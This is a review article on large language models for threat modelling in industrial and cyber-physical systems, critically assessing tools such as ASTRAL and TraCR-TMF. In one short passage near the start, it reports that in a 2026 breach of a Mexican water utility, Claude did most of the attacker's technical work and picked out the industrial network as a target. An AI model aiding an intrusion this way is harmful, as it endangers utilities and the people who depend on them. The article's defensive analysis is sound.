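# Large language models for threat and attack modelling in industrial and cyber-physical systems: what published studies built and where they fall short

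## Threat modelling for industrial systems and what language models add

Threat modelling means working out, before an incident, who could attack a system, how they might do it and what to do about it. The resulting threat model is a structured account of the system's parts, the threats to them and the countermeasures. Software teams do this for their products, and engineers do it for cyber-physical systems such as cars, power grids and water plants, in which computers sense and control a physical process. An industrial control system consists of the controllers, operator screens and networks that run a plant or utility. Practitioners call its technology operational technology (OT) to distinguish it from office information technology (IT).

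Since about 2024, researchers have used large language models for parts of this work. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, which allows it to answer questions, summarise documents and draft a list of threats. Researchers are interested in these models because threat modelling takes a lot of skilled people's time and most of its inputs are text. *Facilitating Threat Modeling by Leveraging Large Language Models*, by Elsharef, Zeng and Gu, cites an earlier study in which a single threat model took 45 hours in the best case. The paper organises threat modelling around four questions from a group of experienced practitioners: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job?

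### How a plant differs from an office network

An intrusion into an office network usually leads to a loss of data, money or time. In a plant, controllers open valves and start motors, so an intrusion can also injure people or wreck machinery. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* describes a spring 2026 incident at an Israeli food producer, where an intruder destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding it. Because of these physical risks, the US standards agency NIST puts human safety first and protection of the process second in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), and it accepts no security measure that impairs safety.

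Industrial equipment also stays in use longer than office equipment. NIST gives a typical life of 10 to 15 years, sometimes more, for an industrial component and three to five years for an office one. Plants therefore run operating systems whose makers no longer issue fixes. Where a fix exists, both the vendor and the plant have to test it, and the owner has to plan the outage days or weeks ahead. Restarting a machine, which is routine in an office, may halt production.

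Dragos, a security company that sells monitoring for industrial networks, reports in *Launched* (2026) that 25% of vulnerability advisories in 2025 had no patch or other mitigation. It judged that only 3% of vulnerabilities needed action at once, 71% could wait for the next maintenance or for some other safeguard, and 27% did not merit any repair. A threat model that merely lists every known flaw in a plant is therefore of little use to the people running it, who need to know which few matter.

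Nor can an analyst count on an accurate drawing of the plant. Cyber agencies from seven countries contributed to joint guidance on this, which CISA (2025), the American agency among them, announced in September 2025. In UK NCSC's *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, the agencies warn that operators can "lack a holistic view of their environment". Older plants drift away from their original designs, and where nobody recorded the changes, the knowledge sits with the staff. Scanning the network to see what is there can freeze or crash old devices. (Incomplete documentation is a research problem of its own, and one system, ASTRAL, takes it as its starting point.)

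A good record of the plant is also valuable to an attacker, and because the equipment changes so slowly, a leaked diagram stays useful for years. An engineer who pastes the plant's architecture into a chatbot run by another company has sent that diagram outside their organisation. Elsharef and colleagues list the privacy of design documents among the limits of their approach.

Attackers have also lacked industrial knowledge. They can often reach a controller easily, but learning which change would do damage takes years in the industry, and Help Net Security says this gap has kept physical sabotage rare. In January 2026, an attacker with no industrial aims broke into the office network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. Dragos reports in *AI in the Breach* that Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work and independently identified the utility's industrial side as an important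 target. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the industrial network and saw no new industrial capability, but it concluded that such models make OT more visible to intruders already inside IT.

### An exercise from start to finish

An invented greenhouse can illustrate the usual threat modelling procedure, using the steps in Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*. A controller reads the temperature sensors and runs the heating and the roof vents. The grower sets the temperature on an operator screen in the shed. A computer in the farm office collects the readings, and the firm that installed the heating can log in from outside to service it.

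The team first writes down what the system is for and what is worth protecting: the tomatoes, the people who work there, the boiler and the records. Then it draws a data-flow diagram, with a box for each part and an arrow for each data flow, labelled with the data it carries. Next it marks the trust boundaries, which are lines across which nobody should trust data or users without a check. The greenhouse has an obvious one between the internet and the controller, where the heating firm connects, and another between the office computer and the controller. There is also one around the sensors, because anyone who picks tomatoes can touch them. People who usually model websites might forget this one.

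Next the team goes through the diagram and asks what could go wrong with each element. The usual checklist is STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of threat.

| Kind of threat | Meaning | In the greenhouse | A countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone or something else | A stranger logs in as the heating firm | A personal account for each technician, with a second login step |
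| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone alters the temperature setting | A controller that refuses settings outside a safe range |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | Staff share one login, so no one knows who changed the setting | Separate logins and a log of changes |
| Information disclosure | Data reaching people with no right to it | The wiring and network plans leak | Few copies, and a list of who holds them |
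| Denial of service | Making something unavailable | The operator screen freezes on a cold night | Manual controls next to the boiler |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | An office account meant for reading records can change settings | A link that only lets data out to the office |

Microsoft recommends STRIDE for beginners, who might otherwise overlook a whole category of threat, but warns that it does not replace thinking like an attacker. STRIDE's six categories cover what happens to data, accounts and services, but not the physical consequences for an industrial plant. If an attack changes the temperature at which tomatoes are grown, for example, someone who knows tomatoes has to work out what that would do to the crop. NIST notes more generally that experts in control systems often have to talk to experts in the process itself to understand the physical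 effects.

An attack tree helps with this, because it starts from the harm. Schneier, in *Attack Trees*, an article of 1999, put the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it below. Some sub-goals are alternatives, so one is enough, and others are joint, so the attacker needs all of them. For the greenhouse:

- The crop dies from heat (needs both)
  - The greenhouse overheats (any one is enough)
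    - Someone raises the temperature setting
    - The controller receives false readings
    - The vents stay shut
  - Nobody notices in time (any one is enough)
    - The alarm fails to reach the grower
    - The screen shows a normal temperature

An attacker must succeed on both sides of the joint at the top of the tree, so the grower only has to secure one. A cheap battery thermometer that calls the grower's phone and has no connection to the controller secures one side, whatever happens to the heating. A list of STRIDE threats would not have made this option obvious. The team then records each threat and countermeasure as a task, gives it a priority and later tests whether the countermeasure works.

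An attack path is an ordered chain of steps from one entry point to a harmful effect. An attack graph is a network diagram that shows many such paths through one system. It is built from the system's layout, whereas an attack tree is built from a single goal. In the car industry, vehicle security regulations require a form of threat modelling called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA).

### MITRE ATT&CK and its industrial matrix

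The greenhouse team had to think up its threats, whereas ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, records what attackers have actually done. It sorts their behaviour into tactics, which are attackers' aims, and techniques, which are the ways they pursue them. Some techniques are divided into sub-techniques. Every technique has an identifier, so two analysts can be sure they mean the same thing, and a researcher can check a language model's answer against an expert's without comparing paragraphs of prose.

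ATT&CK has separate matrices for company networks ("enterprise"), mobile phones and industrial control systems. According to *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025), MITRE released the industrial matrix in 2020 and built it on the enterprise model. It concentrates on the lowest levels of a plant: the physical process with its sensors and valves, the controllers that drive it, and the supervision directly above. Some of its tactics don't apply to an office, such as "inhibit response function", which appears in MITRE's *April 2026 ICS Updates* (2026) and covers keeping alarms, safety systems and operators from reacting to a dangerous state. This tactic corresponds to the branch of the greenhouse tree in which nobody notices the problem.

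The current version, v20, dates from 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) gives these counts:

| | Enterprise | Industrial |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 12 |
| Techniques | 227 | 78 |
| Sub-techniques | 479 | 26 |
| Attacker groups | 178 | 14 |
| Campaigns | 57 | 10 |
| Pieces of software | 842 | 25 |
| Types of plant equipment ("assets") | none | 18 |

MITRE's industrial matrix rests on ten documented campaigns, against 57 for the enterprise matrix. It therefore draws on much less experience, and a plant can face threats that nobody has catalogued yet. The industrial matrix gained sub-techniques only with v19, in the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), so any earlier study scored its models against a list without them.

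Each publicly known software vulnerability gets a CVE identifier, and the US National Vulnerability Database describes and rates them. Elsharef and colleagues counted over 231,000 entries at the time of their study, more than any engineer can remember, with about 27,000 added in 2023.

### Automation before language models

Programs automated parts of threat modelling long before chatbots. The best-known is Microsoft's free Threat Modeling Tool, first released in 2014. The user draws a data-flow diagram from ready-made shapes, and the program generates a list of threats. Microsoft's *Threat modeling tool* explains that each threat has an "include" rule and an "exclude" rule, both written by hand. For example, the program lists a well-known attack on websites if the diagram contains a web server or web application, unless the user has marked that element as cleaning both its input and its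 output.

So the program can only return threats already in its library. To get a threat particular to a greenhouse controller, someone has to add that controller to the template and write the rule. Elsharef and colleagues also mention duplicate threats, missing advice on countermeasures, and no regard for the wider setting, such as a network of connected devices. According to *ThreatForest* (2026), diagram tools offer canned threats for each type of element and leave the reasoning to the user. The paper presents a rival system, which generates attack trees, but its description of diagram tools is hard to dispute.

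Rule-based attack graphs go further by working out chains of attacks. *MulVAL*, a classic analyser presented by Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel in 2005, takes formal descriptions of vulnerabilities and of the network and derives which multistage attacks an intruder could carry out across several machines. The logic is sound within its limits, and anyone can rerun it and get the same graph from the same input. Most of the effort goes into preparing that input.

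A study that uses no language model shows how much work and guessing attack modelling takes. In *An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs*, Miranda, Banjar and colleagues (2026), a team from the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro and Siemens, analysed the blueprint that Siemens publishes for water treatment plants. They started with a structured file of the devices, connections and security zones. They searched the vendor's advisories for each device's vulnerabilities, and because one product can have several names, they had to compile a list of aliases by hand. Rules then translated each CVE into what an attacker needs beforehand and what the attacker gains. Finally, a program traced paths through the network from a chosen starting point and recorded every attack chain that the rules allowed.

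The translation is the weak spot because 2,726 of the 3,558 classified vulnerabilities, over three quarters, matched no rule about consequences, and the program assumes that exploiting them gains the attacker nothing. Miranda and colleagues chose this assumption to avoid false paths, but it can hide real ones. The program also ignores firmware versions and installed patches, so it can add false paths by including flaws that a given plant may have fixed years ago. They justify this by the slow pace of patching in industry, which is reasonable for the average plant but may not hold for a particular one.

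The results they draw are sensible. With the blueprint as designed, an attacker who got through the outer firewall did not reach the control zones; with one misconfigured inner firewall, the attacker did; with the outer firewall patched, no path led in from outside. I would not lean on the probabilities, though.</thinking>The team took a public score for the likelihood that attackers will exploit each vulnerability and multiplied the scores along a path:

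P(path) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

For a device that several paths lead to, they combined the paths:

P(target) = 1 − (1 − P(path 1)) × (1 − P(path 2)) × …

The second formula holds only if the paths succeed or fail independently, but every path to a device ends with the same step, exploiting the flaw in the device itself. For one device that flaw has a score of 0.33, so on the study's own assumptions the chance of a compromise cannot be higher than 0.33. The formula gives 0.99 because it counts that step separately for each of 13 paths. The team also did not compare any of its paths with a real or simulated plant, and names a test on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the plant, as future work.

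### What language models change, and the vocabulary

Given a plain description of the greenhouse, a language model will produce threats for the controller, the vents and the heating firm's login without a template or hand-written rules. It can also read the manuals and advisories that people previously had to turn into structured files. However, there is no guarantee that each threat follows from a rule, and the model may give different answers to the same question.

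Much of the research concerns how to prompt the model. A *zero-shot* prompt states the task without a worked example. A *few-shot* prompt adds a few solved cases, such as the finished threat lists of two other greenhouses. In *chain-of-thought* prompting, the model writes out its intermediate steps before it answers. *Prompt chaining* splits the job into several prompts and passes the output of each to the next, for example to list components, then trust boundaries, then threats. If the model omits a component in the first step, the later steps will lack it too.

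*Grounding* ties a model's output to outside material such as a catalogue, a database or a system description. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search step finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on examples of the task. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) dates both few-shot prompting and RAG to 2020.

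A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Grounding reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. Elsharef and colleagues saw a model with retrieval expand the abbreviation MTK as "Migration Trust Anchors" instead of "Migration Transport Keys", then build an explanation on the wrong name. In another case, the output of the same set-up stated that the documents did not contain the answer. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the SECURE benchmark as using material on industrial control systems to test whether models can recognise when an answer is missing, extract facts and reason about risk.

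Researchers score a model by comparing its output with a *reference answer* from experts, records or simulation. When this takes too much work, some use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores the output instead. A judge is fast and inexpensive, but it may miss the same things as the model it grades.

The first studies of 2024 covered design documents and banking systems. In a February workshop paper, Elsharef and colleagues asked Llama 2, an open model from Meta, 72 questions about twelve design documents, and two people judged over 75% of the answers acceptable. Retrieval made the answers more relevant and cut their average length from 253 words to 74. The study did not produce a complete threat model. *ThreatModeling-LLM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) combined chain-of-thought prompting with fine-tuning on 50 banking systems, which raised a small model's accuracy on countermeasure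 codes from 0.36 to 0.69. People had assigned those codes, but the reference threats came from Microsoft's tool, so the model was learning to imitate the tool's rule library when it identified threats.

Larger and more specialised models have not yet made threat modelling reliable. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on sorting threats to 5G mobile networks into the STRIDE categories, which is easier than finding the threats. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were "neither consistent nor sufficient for reliable threat modelling", and some outputs were not valid answers.

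## ASTRAL and systems whose documentation is incomplete

Microsoft's tool needs a finished diagram, and the attack graphs for the Siemens water plant needed a structured file of every device and connection. Many operators have neither. ASTRAL, a prototype that a team at Singapore Management University published in 2026, starts from whatever an operator does have, such as a partial diagram or a rough schematic. A language model that can read images first rebuilds the architecture from these scraps. It then produces threats and attack paths, and in a third phase a Bayesian network turns them into a risk score. (The name stands for Architecture-Centric Security Threat Risk Assessment using LLMs.)

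A gap in a drawing can be filled in many plausible ways, and usually only someone who knows the plant can tell which is right.

### The heating outage in Lviv

The ASTRAL team's running example is a January 2024 attack in which hackers disrupted a municipal heating company in Lviv, in western Ukraine. Dragos, which discovered the FrostyGoop malware in a public repository that April, reports that the company heated over 600 apartment buildings and that repairs took almost two days in sub-zero temperatures. Ukraine's security service, quoted in The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter* (2024), said that more than 600 households lost heating and hot water and that the consequences were "quickly neutralized". The two accounts are far apart, since 600 households could fit into a handful of large buildings. The team uses the larger figure.

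FrostyGoop sends commands over Modbus TCP, a protocol that many different kinds of industrial devices use to exchange readings and settings. According to Dragos, it was the first malware to disrupt physical equipment through Modbus TCP. Dragos also judged that the exposure of control devices to the internet had made the attack easier.

Public reports on the heating system cover its zones, supervisory computers and field devices, but omit or only hint at the manufacturers, firmware versions, firewall rules and exact location of the remote access. From these reports the team drew an incomplete data-flow diagram in Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool and gave it to ASTRAL. The other two test cases, a medical system and a solar installation, also start from drawings that lack detail. None of the three cases covers the other common problem, a diagram that is wrong because the plant has since been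 rewired.

### Filling the gaps

ASTRAL can run on models from several companies, and the team mainly used Mistral AI's Mistral Medium 3.1. The model writes a structured description of the system, covering its components, trust boundaries, data flows and possible entry points. The user can then ask follow-up questions, for example to have the model recheck the product names on the labels. This process sends the plant's diagram to an outside provider, which is the privacy problem that Elsharef and colleagues raised.

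The team describes two ways to fill gaps. In *pattern completion*, the language model compares the fragments with standard layouts, such as the Purdue model, which sorts a plant into levels from the physical process at the bottom to the office network at the top. If a drawing shows sensors and an operator screen but nothing between them, the language model can infer a controller. *Constrained inference* limits such additions to arrangements that industrial standards allow. For instance, an office server cannot be placed among the controllers, and field devices may use only industrial protocols.

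Written rules in the prompt, which the team calls *semantic guardrails*, hold the model to this and prescribe the format of the answer. The team also keeps the model's randomness low through two settings. It sets *temperature*, which controls how freely the model departs from the most probable next word, to 0.1. It sets *top-p*, which limits how much of the vocabulary the model may choose from, to a permissive 0.9. A top-p near 0 leaves only the most probable words.

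Rules of this kind produce a textbook version of the plant, which is a problem for a security tool because a threat model ought to find connections that should not exist. A language model that may only propose permitted arrangements is less likely to propose such a connection. Miranda and colleagues found that one misconfigured inner firewall was enough to open the control zones of their water plant. The control devices in Lviv were reachable from the internet, which the standard layout is meant to prevent.

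It is also unclear how much ASTRAL infers in this phase. The team says the model fills in missing parts, but the instruction it published for the heating case tells the model not to infer anything that the diagram does not show. The team nevertheless credits ASTRAL with reconstructing how operator screens and controllers check identities, which it lists among the details missing from the diagram. These details may have come from the second phase, where the rules are looser. The team's summary of the heating case also gives five trust boundaries that seem to fit a web service better than a heating plant, running from a client through a programming interface, a database and a processing step to an export. The chain in the medical case, from a wearable sensor through a gateway and the cloud to the patient record, is more plausible.

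### Threats and attack paths

In the second phase, the team changes the model's role from system architect to security expert. The model works through the STRIDE categories and a seventh, *lateral movement*, in which an intruder moves between machines inside a network. For each threat it writes a scenario and a possible impact. It then arranges the material in an attack tree, with disruption of the physical process at the root. The team counts seven new attack paths for the heating system, nine for the medical system and five for the solar installation, compared with the original drawings. It does not report that anyone checked whether these paths could work.

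In this phase, the model has to list the information it lacked, such as how users log in or how the safety system connects, so the operator can look it up and run the analysis again. This list may be the most useful output for a plant with poor records, because it doesn't depend on the model guessing correctly.

The model is also restricted to listing CVEs that appear in the documents, which should keep it from inventing identifiers. But a diagram without product names or versions will yield few CVEs or none. In a poorly documented plant, most of the weaknesses in the attack tree will therefore be the model's own proposals, and this strongly affects the risk score.

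### From attack tree to risk score

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each event has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a stranger gets hold of the heating firm's login to the greenhouse. If that happens, the chance that somebody changes the temperature setting is 50%. If it does not, the chance is 1%, from ordinary mistakes. The overall chance of a changed setting is then

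0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.108

The calculation also works in reverse. If the grower finds the setting changed, the chance that a stranger has the login rises from 20% to 0.1 / 0.108, or about 93%. A probability revised using evidence is called a *posterior*.

ASTRAL's network has three main kinds of node: assets such as a controller, vulnerabilities, and hazards such as the loss of the heating system. A chain of four prompts converts the attack tree into this network and fills in its values. A standard algorithm then calculates two probabilities for the attacker's goal, one for a successful attack and one for a severe impact. The risk score is their product. For the heating system:

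0.3404 × 0.6204 = 0.2112, or 21.12%

| | Heating | Medical | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Partial data-flow diagram | High-level schematic | Bayesian network graph |
| Chance of successful attack | 0.3404 | 0.6214 | 0.0858 |
| Chance of severe impact | 0.6204 | 0.6300 | 0.5772 |
| Risk score | 21.12% | 39.15% | 4.95% |
| System availability | 25.04% | 14.01% | 38.65% |

The chance of severe impact is nearly the same in all three cases, so the scores differ almost entirely because of the chance of success. The team takes the solar installation's availability of 38.65% to mean that its core functions would "remain largely operational" under attack, which is a strange conclusion from a figure below 40%.

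The solar case started from an existing Bayesian network, so someone had already worked out which parts affect which. That makes it very different from a plant with missing documentation.

### Where the probabilities come from

The team took the calculation from its own paper, *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Real-Time Incident Mitigation in Critical Infrastructure* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2025), which sets out a separate rule for each kind of node.

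For a vulnerability with a CVE identifier, ASTRAL estimates the chance of exploitation from public data. It takes the highest of three values: a forecast of the chance that someone will exploit the flaw within 30 days, an estimate of the chance that someone already has, and a 1 if the flaw is on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. One flaw in a solar company's cloud service has a severity of 9.1 out of 10, but its estimated chance of exploitation is only 0.0342.

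The ASTRAL study estimates each asset's failure rate from the literature and the specifications of similar products, then applies it to the asset's time in service. For simplicity, it counts that time from 1 January 2024 for every asset. A hazard gets a probability of 1 if the asset that leads to it fails or the hazard that leads to it occurs.

Weaknesses without a CVE have no public data. For these, somebody rates how easy the weakness is to exploit, using the categories of the common severity scale, and a formula turns the rating into a number r. Huang and colleagues do not trust this number much, so they blend it with a default of 0.5:

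calibrated probability = (0.5 / 0.0025 + r / 0.04) / (1 / 0.0025 + 1 / 0.04) = (200 + 25r) / 425

The assumed variances, 0.0025 for the default and 0.04 for the rating, reflect how much each is trusted and give the default about 94% of the weight.

ASTRAL's published numbers fit this formula exactly. In the heating case, a weak login on the operator screen is rated 0.47, which the formula converts to a probability of 0.4982. In the solar case, a weakness that requires physical access to the inverter is rated 0.11, which becomes 0.4771. The first rating is about four times the second, but the resulting probabilities are almost equal. The scale's highest rating is about 0.473, and even a rating of zero would give 0.4706. So every weakness without a CVE gets a probability between 0.47 and 0.50, whether an attacker can reach it over the internet or needs physical access.

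ASTRAL gives each of these probabilities a 95% interval, for example 0.4032 to 0.5933 for the operator screen. The intervals follow from the assumed variances, not from data on how often attackers exploit such weaknesses.

The blending also rates undocumented weaknesses as far more likely to be exploited than documented ones. The cloud flaw with a severity of 9.1 enters the calculation at 0.0342, while a weakness that a language model has only suggested enters at 0.47 or more, about 14 times as high. If the model invents a weakness, the network will give it nearly even odds of exploitation.

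Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the default dominates the result. They chose this so that one unreliable rating could not swing the result, and they leave setting the default's strength from data to future work. That concern is a fair reason to distrust the rating, but it does not justify a default of 0.5. In another of their cases, a 2015 attack on the Ukrainian power grid, they used a default of 0.3, which they call a "toy mean". With the same low trust in the rating, one weakness in that case comes to 0.30 with a default of 0.3 and 0.49 with a default of 0.5.

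The language model probably supplies the ratings, since the team says the four prompts automate filling in the network, but the ratings have only about 6% of the weight in the score. The model mainly influences the structure of the network, because it determines which weaknesses and hazards the network includes and which arrows connect them.

In a third case from the earlier paper, Huang and colleagues modelled a hypothetical attack on a railway signalling system twice, once with probabilities from severity ratings and once with the 30-day forecasts. For the eight weaknesses, the first set of probabilities was between 24 and 161 times as high as the second, but both runs gave a 0.1574 chance of success and a 1.0000 chance of severe impact. They conclude that the graph's structure is the dominant driver of the outcome. People built that graph, drawing on the first author's years of work with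 such railway systems, whereas ASTRAL has a language model build it.

The impact half of the score also depends on the network's structure. Huang and colleagues define the probability of impact for an asset or a hazard as the number of nodes directly below it divided by the number of nodes in the whole network. This measures how well connected a part is, so a pressure valve with one node below it would count for less than an office server with five. Multiplying this figure by a chance of success does not give the probability of harm. The product also doesn't refer to any particular period, because it mixes 30-day forecasts with failures since January 2024.

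There is little evidence to check the scores against, and what exists gives little reason to trust them. The 2015 attack on the Ukrainian grid was real, but the method gives it a risk score of 3.92%, far below the 39.15% for the hypothetical medical attack. A single event doesn't prove the score wrong, because unlikely events do happen. Huang and colleagues explain the low score by the length of the attack, because each further step lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds. They warn practitioners not to set priorities by the score alone.

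They also argue that the method is not miscalibrated, because assuming weaker security would bring the modifier for the attacker's prospects close to its maximum of 1.0 and raise the score. But they had already set that modifier to 1.0 for this case.

The solar scores also vary considerably. Working from the same research report on solar inverters, Huang and colleagues reported 23.39% in one version of their paper and 43.07% in a later one, while ASTRAL's score was 4.95%. The networks differ, so the scores need not agree, but an operator deciding whether to worry about the inverters would get a different answer from each.

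### The ablation study

The team ran an *ablation study*, removing or changing one part of ASTRAL at a time to see which parts matter. They compared the full system with four variants: one given text without diagrams, one without guardrails, one with a high temperature (0.9) and one with a low top-p (0.1). They ran each of the five versions ten times on each of the three cases, always with Mistral Medium 3.1.

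The main measure was the number of valid trust boundaries that the model identified, meaning boundaries that respect the documented protocols and the separation between parts of the system. These are the averages over ten runs:

| | Heating | Medical | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ASTRAL | 5.10 | 4.80 | 6.50 |
| Text only | 3.90 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| No guardrails | 4.00 | 4.30 | 4.70 |
| High temperature | 7.50 | 7.90 | 6.70 |
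| Low top-p | 6.70 | 8.60 | 5.40 |

Without diagrams, the count fell by 23.5% for the heating system, 14.6% for the medical system and 43.1% for the solar installation. The team calls all three drops significant, but its table lists the medical one as not significant, even at the lenient threshold of p ≤ 0.10. The broad finding is still plausible, since a model that sees the diagram should find more of what it shows.

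Removing the guardrails lowered the count by 10.4% in the medical case and 27.7% in the solar case. For the heating system the paper reports 11.6%, but a drop from 5.10 to 4.00 is 21.6%, so this is probably a typing error. More importantly, the variant without guardrails produced no usable attack model in any of the three cases.

The study doesn't show whether models without the guardrails failed because they reasoned badly about the plant or because they formatted their answers differently. Some of the guardrails prescribe the exact format that the next program in the chain has to read, so a difference in format alone could cause a failure.

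The team had no reference list of real boundaries, so the test does not show whether the model's boundaries are correct. A higher count may mean that the model found more real boundaries or that it made more up. The high-temperature variant listed more boundaries than the full system in all three cases, including 47% more for the heating system and 65% more for the medical system. The team chose the wrong setting for ASTRAL if more boundaries are better, and used a poor measure of quality if the extra ones are made up.

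The team's explanation is that randomness helps the model overcome its biases. However, a low top-p makes the output less random, as the team says earlier in the study, and it also raised the count for the heating system and, most of all, for the medical system (by 79%). The explanation cannot account for gains from both more and less randomness.

Two further measures were the same in every variant with guardrails. *Graph connectivity*, the share of components that can be reached from the documented entry points, was 1.00, and the number of *impossible attack paths*, which jump across a separation in the network, was 0.00. Even the variant that saw no diagrams got these perfect scores, so the measures don't distinguish a good reconstruction from a poor one. The team takes the scores as a sign of robustness, but the guardrails already limit the model to permitted connections, so the lack of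 forbidden ones is unsurprising. Showing that the guardrails prevent impossible paths would require figures for the variant without them, which produced nothing to measure.

Last, an LLM judge rated the coherence of each description from 1 to 5. The variant without guardrails had the highest average in every case: 4.89 for heating, 4.89 for medical and 4.81 for solar, against 4.85, 4.84 and 4.73 for the full system. The differences are tiny, but the variant whose output was useless for the next step scored higher. The judge was asked whether each description made sense, and a fluent description can make sense even if it describes the wrong plant.

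### What fourteen practitioners thought

The team also showed ASTRAL to fourteen senior security practitioners from the first author's professional network, six of them chief information security officers. Each had a guided demonstration and then independent access to the tool before filling in an anonymous questionnaire with scales from 1 to 5.

| Question | Average |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | 4.64 |
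| Likelihood of using or recommending it | 4.36 |
| Ease of use | 4.29 |
| Trustworthiness and reliability of the output | 4.00 |

These favourable numbers come from people who knew the tool's maker and had just sat through a personal demonstration, so harsh ratings were unlikely. The team recorded no data on how participants used the tool, so there is no way to tell how long they spent with it. It lists the selection of participants, the small sample and the focus on a single case among the study's limits.

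The written comments are more informative than the averages. Participants liked how quickly ASTRAL turned a diagram into a list of components, boundaries and entry points, which usually takes time to do by hand. One called it a "strong 'first-cut' tool", and it does seem suited to producing a draft for an expert to correct.

They wanted to see where each threat and score came from, and to be able to override the tool's assumptions about impact or ease of exploitation, so that they could correct its output. Some got inconsistent results across different data and scenarios. Others said attack paths were slow to generate, the tool showed too much information at once, the graphics were poor and threats were not marked on the diagram itself. One suggested using scan results and asset databases to check whether a given device and version is vulnerable to an attack.

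They also found that the analysis became more generic when the diagrams or documents did not represent the system accurately. This is a serious limitation for a tool meant to work with incomplete documentation. It is consistent with how the method works, since a model with little information about a particular plant has to rely on general knowledge about plants.

The team concludes that the survey "validated" ASTRAL's usefulness, trustworthiness and reliability, but acknowledges that it measured perceived usefulness and trust and did not directly measure how accurate or complete the reconstructions are. It plans to compare ASTRAL with Microsoft's tool and with Threat Dragon, a free diagram tool, using objective measures of accuracy and completeness. Comparing threat counts alone would not show whether the reconstructions are accurate. Testing that would require hiding part of the drawings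 of a plant whose documentation is complete and current, then comparing what ASTRAL fills in with what is there.

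## Matching weaknesses to catalogued attack techniques in transport and hospital systems

ASTRAL's language model described most weaknesses in its own words, so the team had nothing to check them against. Every ATT&CK technique has an identifier, so a researcher can compare a model's list with an expert's item by item. TraCR-TMF identifies the ATT&CK techniques that could threaten each data flow in a transport system. SMSI, a student project, looks up the known flaws in a hospital system's software, links them to ATT&CK techniques and recommends defences.

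### Transport systems and three amounts of expert help

Salek, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) present TraCR-TMF in *A Large Language Model-Supported Threat Modeling Framework for Transportation Cyber-Physical Systems*. The framework comes from a US transport security research centre led by Clemson University. Its test cases come from the US Department of Transportation's reference architecture, a public set of standard designs for 156 applications such as reversible traffic lanes. An analyst draws the application in Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which lists STRIDE threats for each data flow. A language model then receives a description of the flow, the components it connects, the security requirements and the STRIDE threats, and selects relevant ATT&CK techniques. The team tried three ways of selecting the techniques.

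Retrieval does not require an expert. GPT-4o first lists general types of cyberattack that could affect the flow. A search step then compares each one with the descriptions in ATT&CK and keeps up to three similar techniques. GPT-4o chooses from these. Because the search uses the current edition of ATT&CK, it can return techniques that MITRE added after the model was trained.

Few-shot prompting needs a handful of flows that experts have already solved. In tests with zero to nine examples, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, performed best with eight.

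Fine-tuning needs hundreds of flows that experts have already matched to attack techniques. The team used such flows to fine-tune ModernBERT, an open model with 149 million parameters that reads text but does not generate it. For each technique in the experts' answers, the model outputs a probability that the technique applies to the flow. The model is small enough to run on an organisation's own machine, so the design documents can stay in-house.

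To test the three approaches, the team chose 26 applications at random, with 433 data flows between them, and drew up reference answers with two security experts. Suppose an expert lists four techniques for the flow that carries the greenhouse's temperature setting, and a model proposes five, three of which are on the expert's list. The model's *precision*, the share of its proposals that are right, is 3/5 = 0.60. Its *recall*, the share of the expert's techniques that it found, is 3/4 = 0.75. The *F1 score* combines the two and is low if either is low:

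F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.67

| Approach | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Prompt without examples | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Prompt with one example | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Prompt with eight examples | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Eight expert examples raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 from 0.18 to 0.48, so expert help matters. The comparison between ModernBERT and GPT-4o is less fair. ATT&CK has over 200 techniques, and the two experts did not review all of them for every flow, so their list is incomplete. ModernBERT was trained on that list and could learn which techniques these experts tend to name. GPT-4o chose from the whole catalogue and lost points for any correct technique the experts had not considered. The examples were also given to GPT-4o-mini rather than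 GPT-4o, so the scores cannot isolate the effect of retrieval.

The way the team divided the flows may also have helped ModernBERT. The model trained on four of five parts and predicted the fifth, in rotation. The team balanced the techniques across the parts but mentions no step to keep each application's flows together. An application has about 17 flows on average, many involving the same components, so ModernBERT probably trained on flows closely related to those it was tested on.

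The experts later returned to 50 random flows and judged every technique that ModernBERT had proposed but their own list lacked. They accepted about a quarter of these, which raised precision from 0.64 to 0.73. (The abstract of an earlier version of the paper gave a precision of 90%.) Recall fell from 0.67 to 0.66. Adding a model's correct answers to the reference list cannot lower its recall, so the experts must have changed the list in some other way too. They did not repeat the check for retrieval or few-shot prompting, where it might have made more difference.

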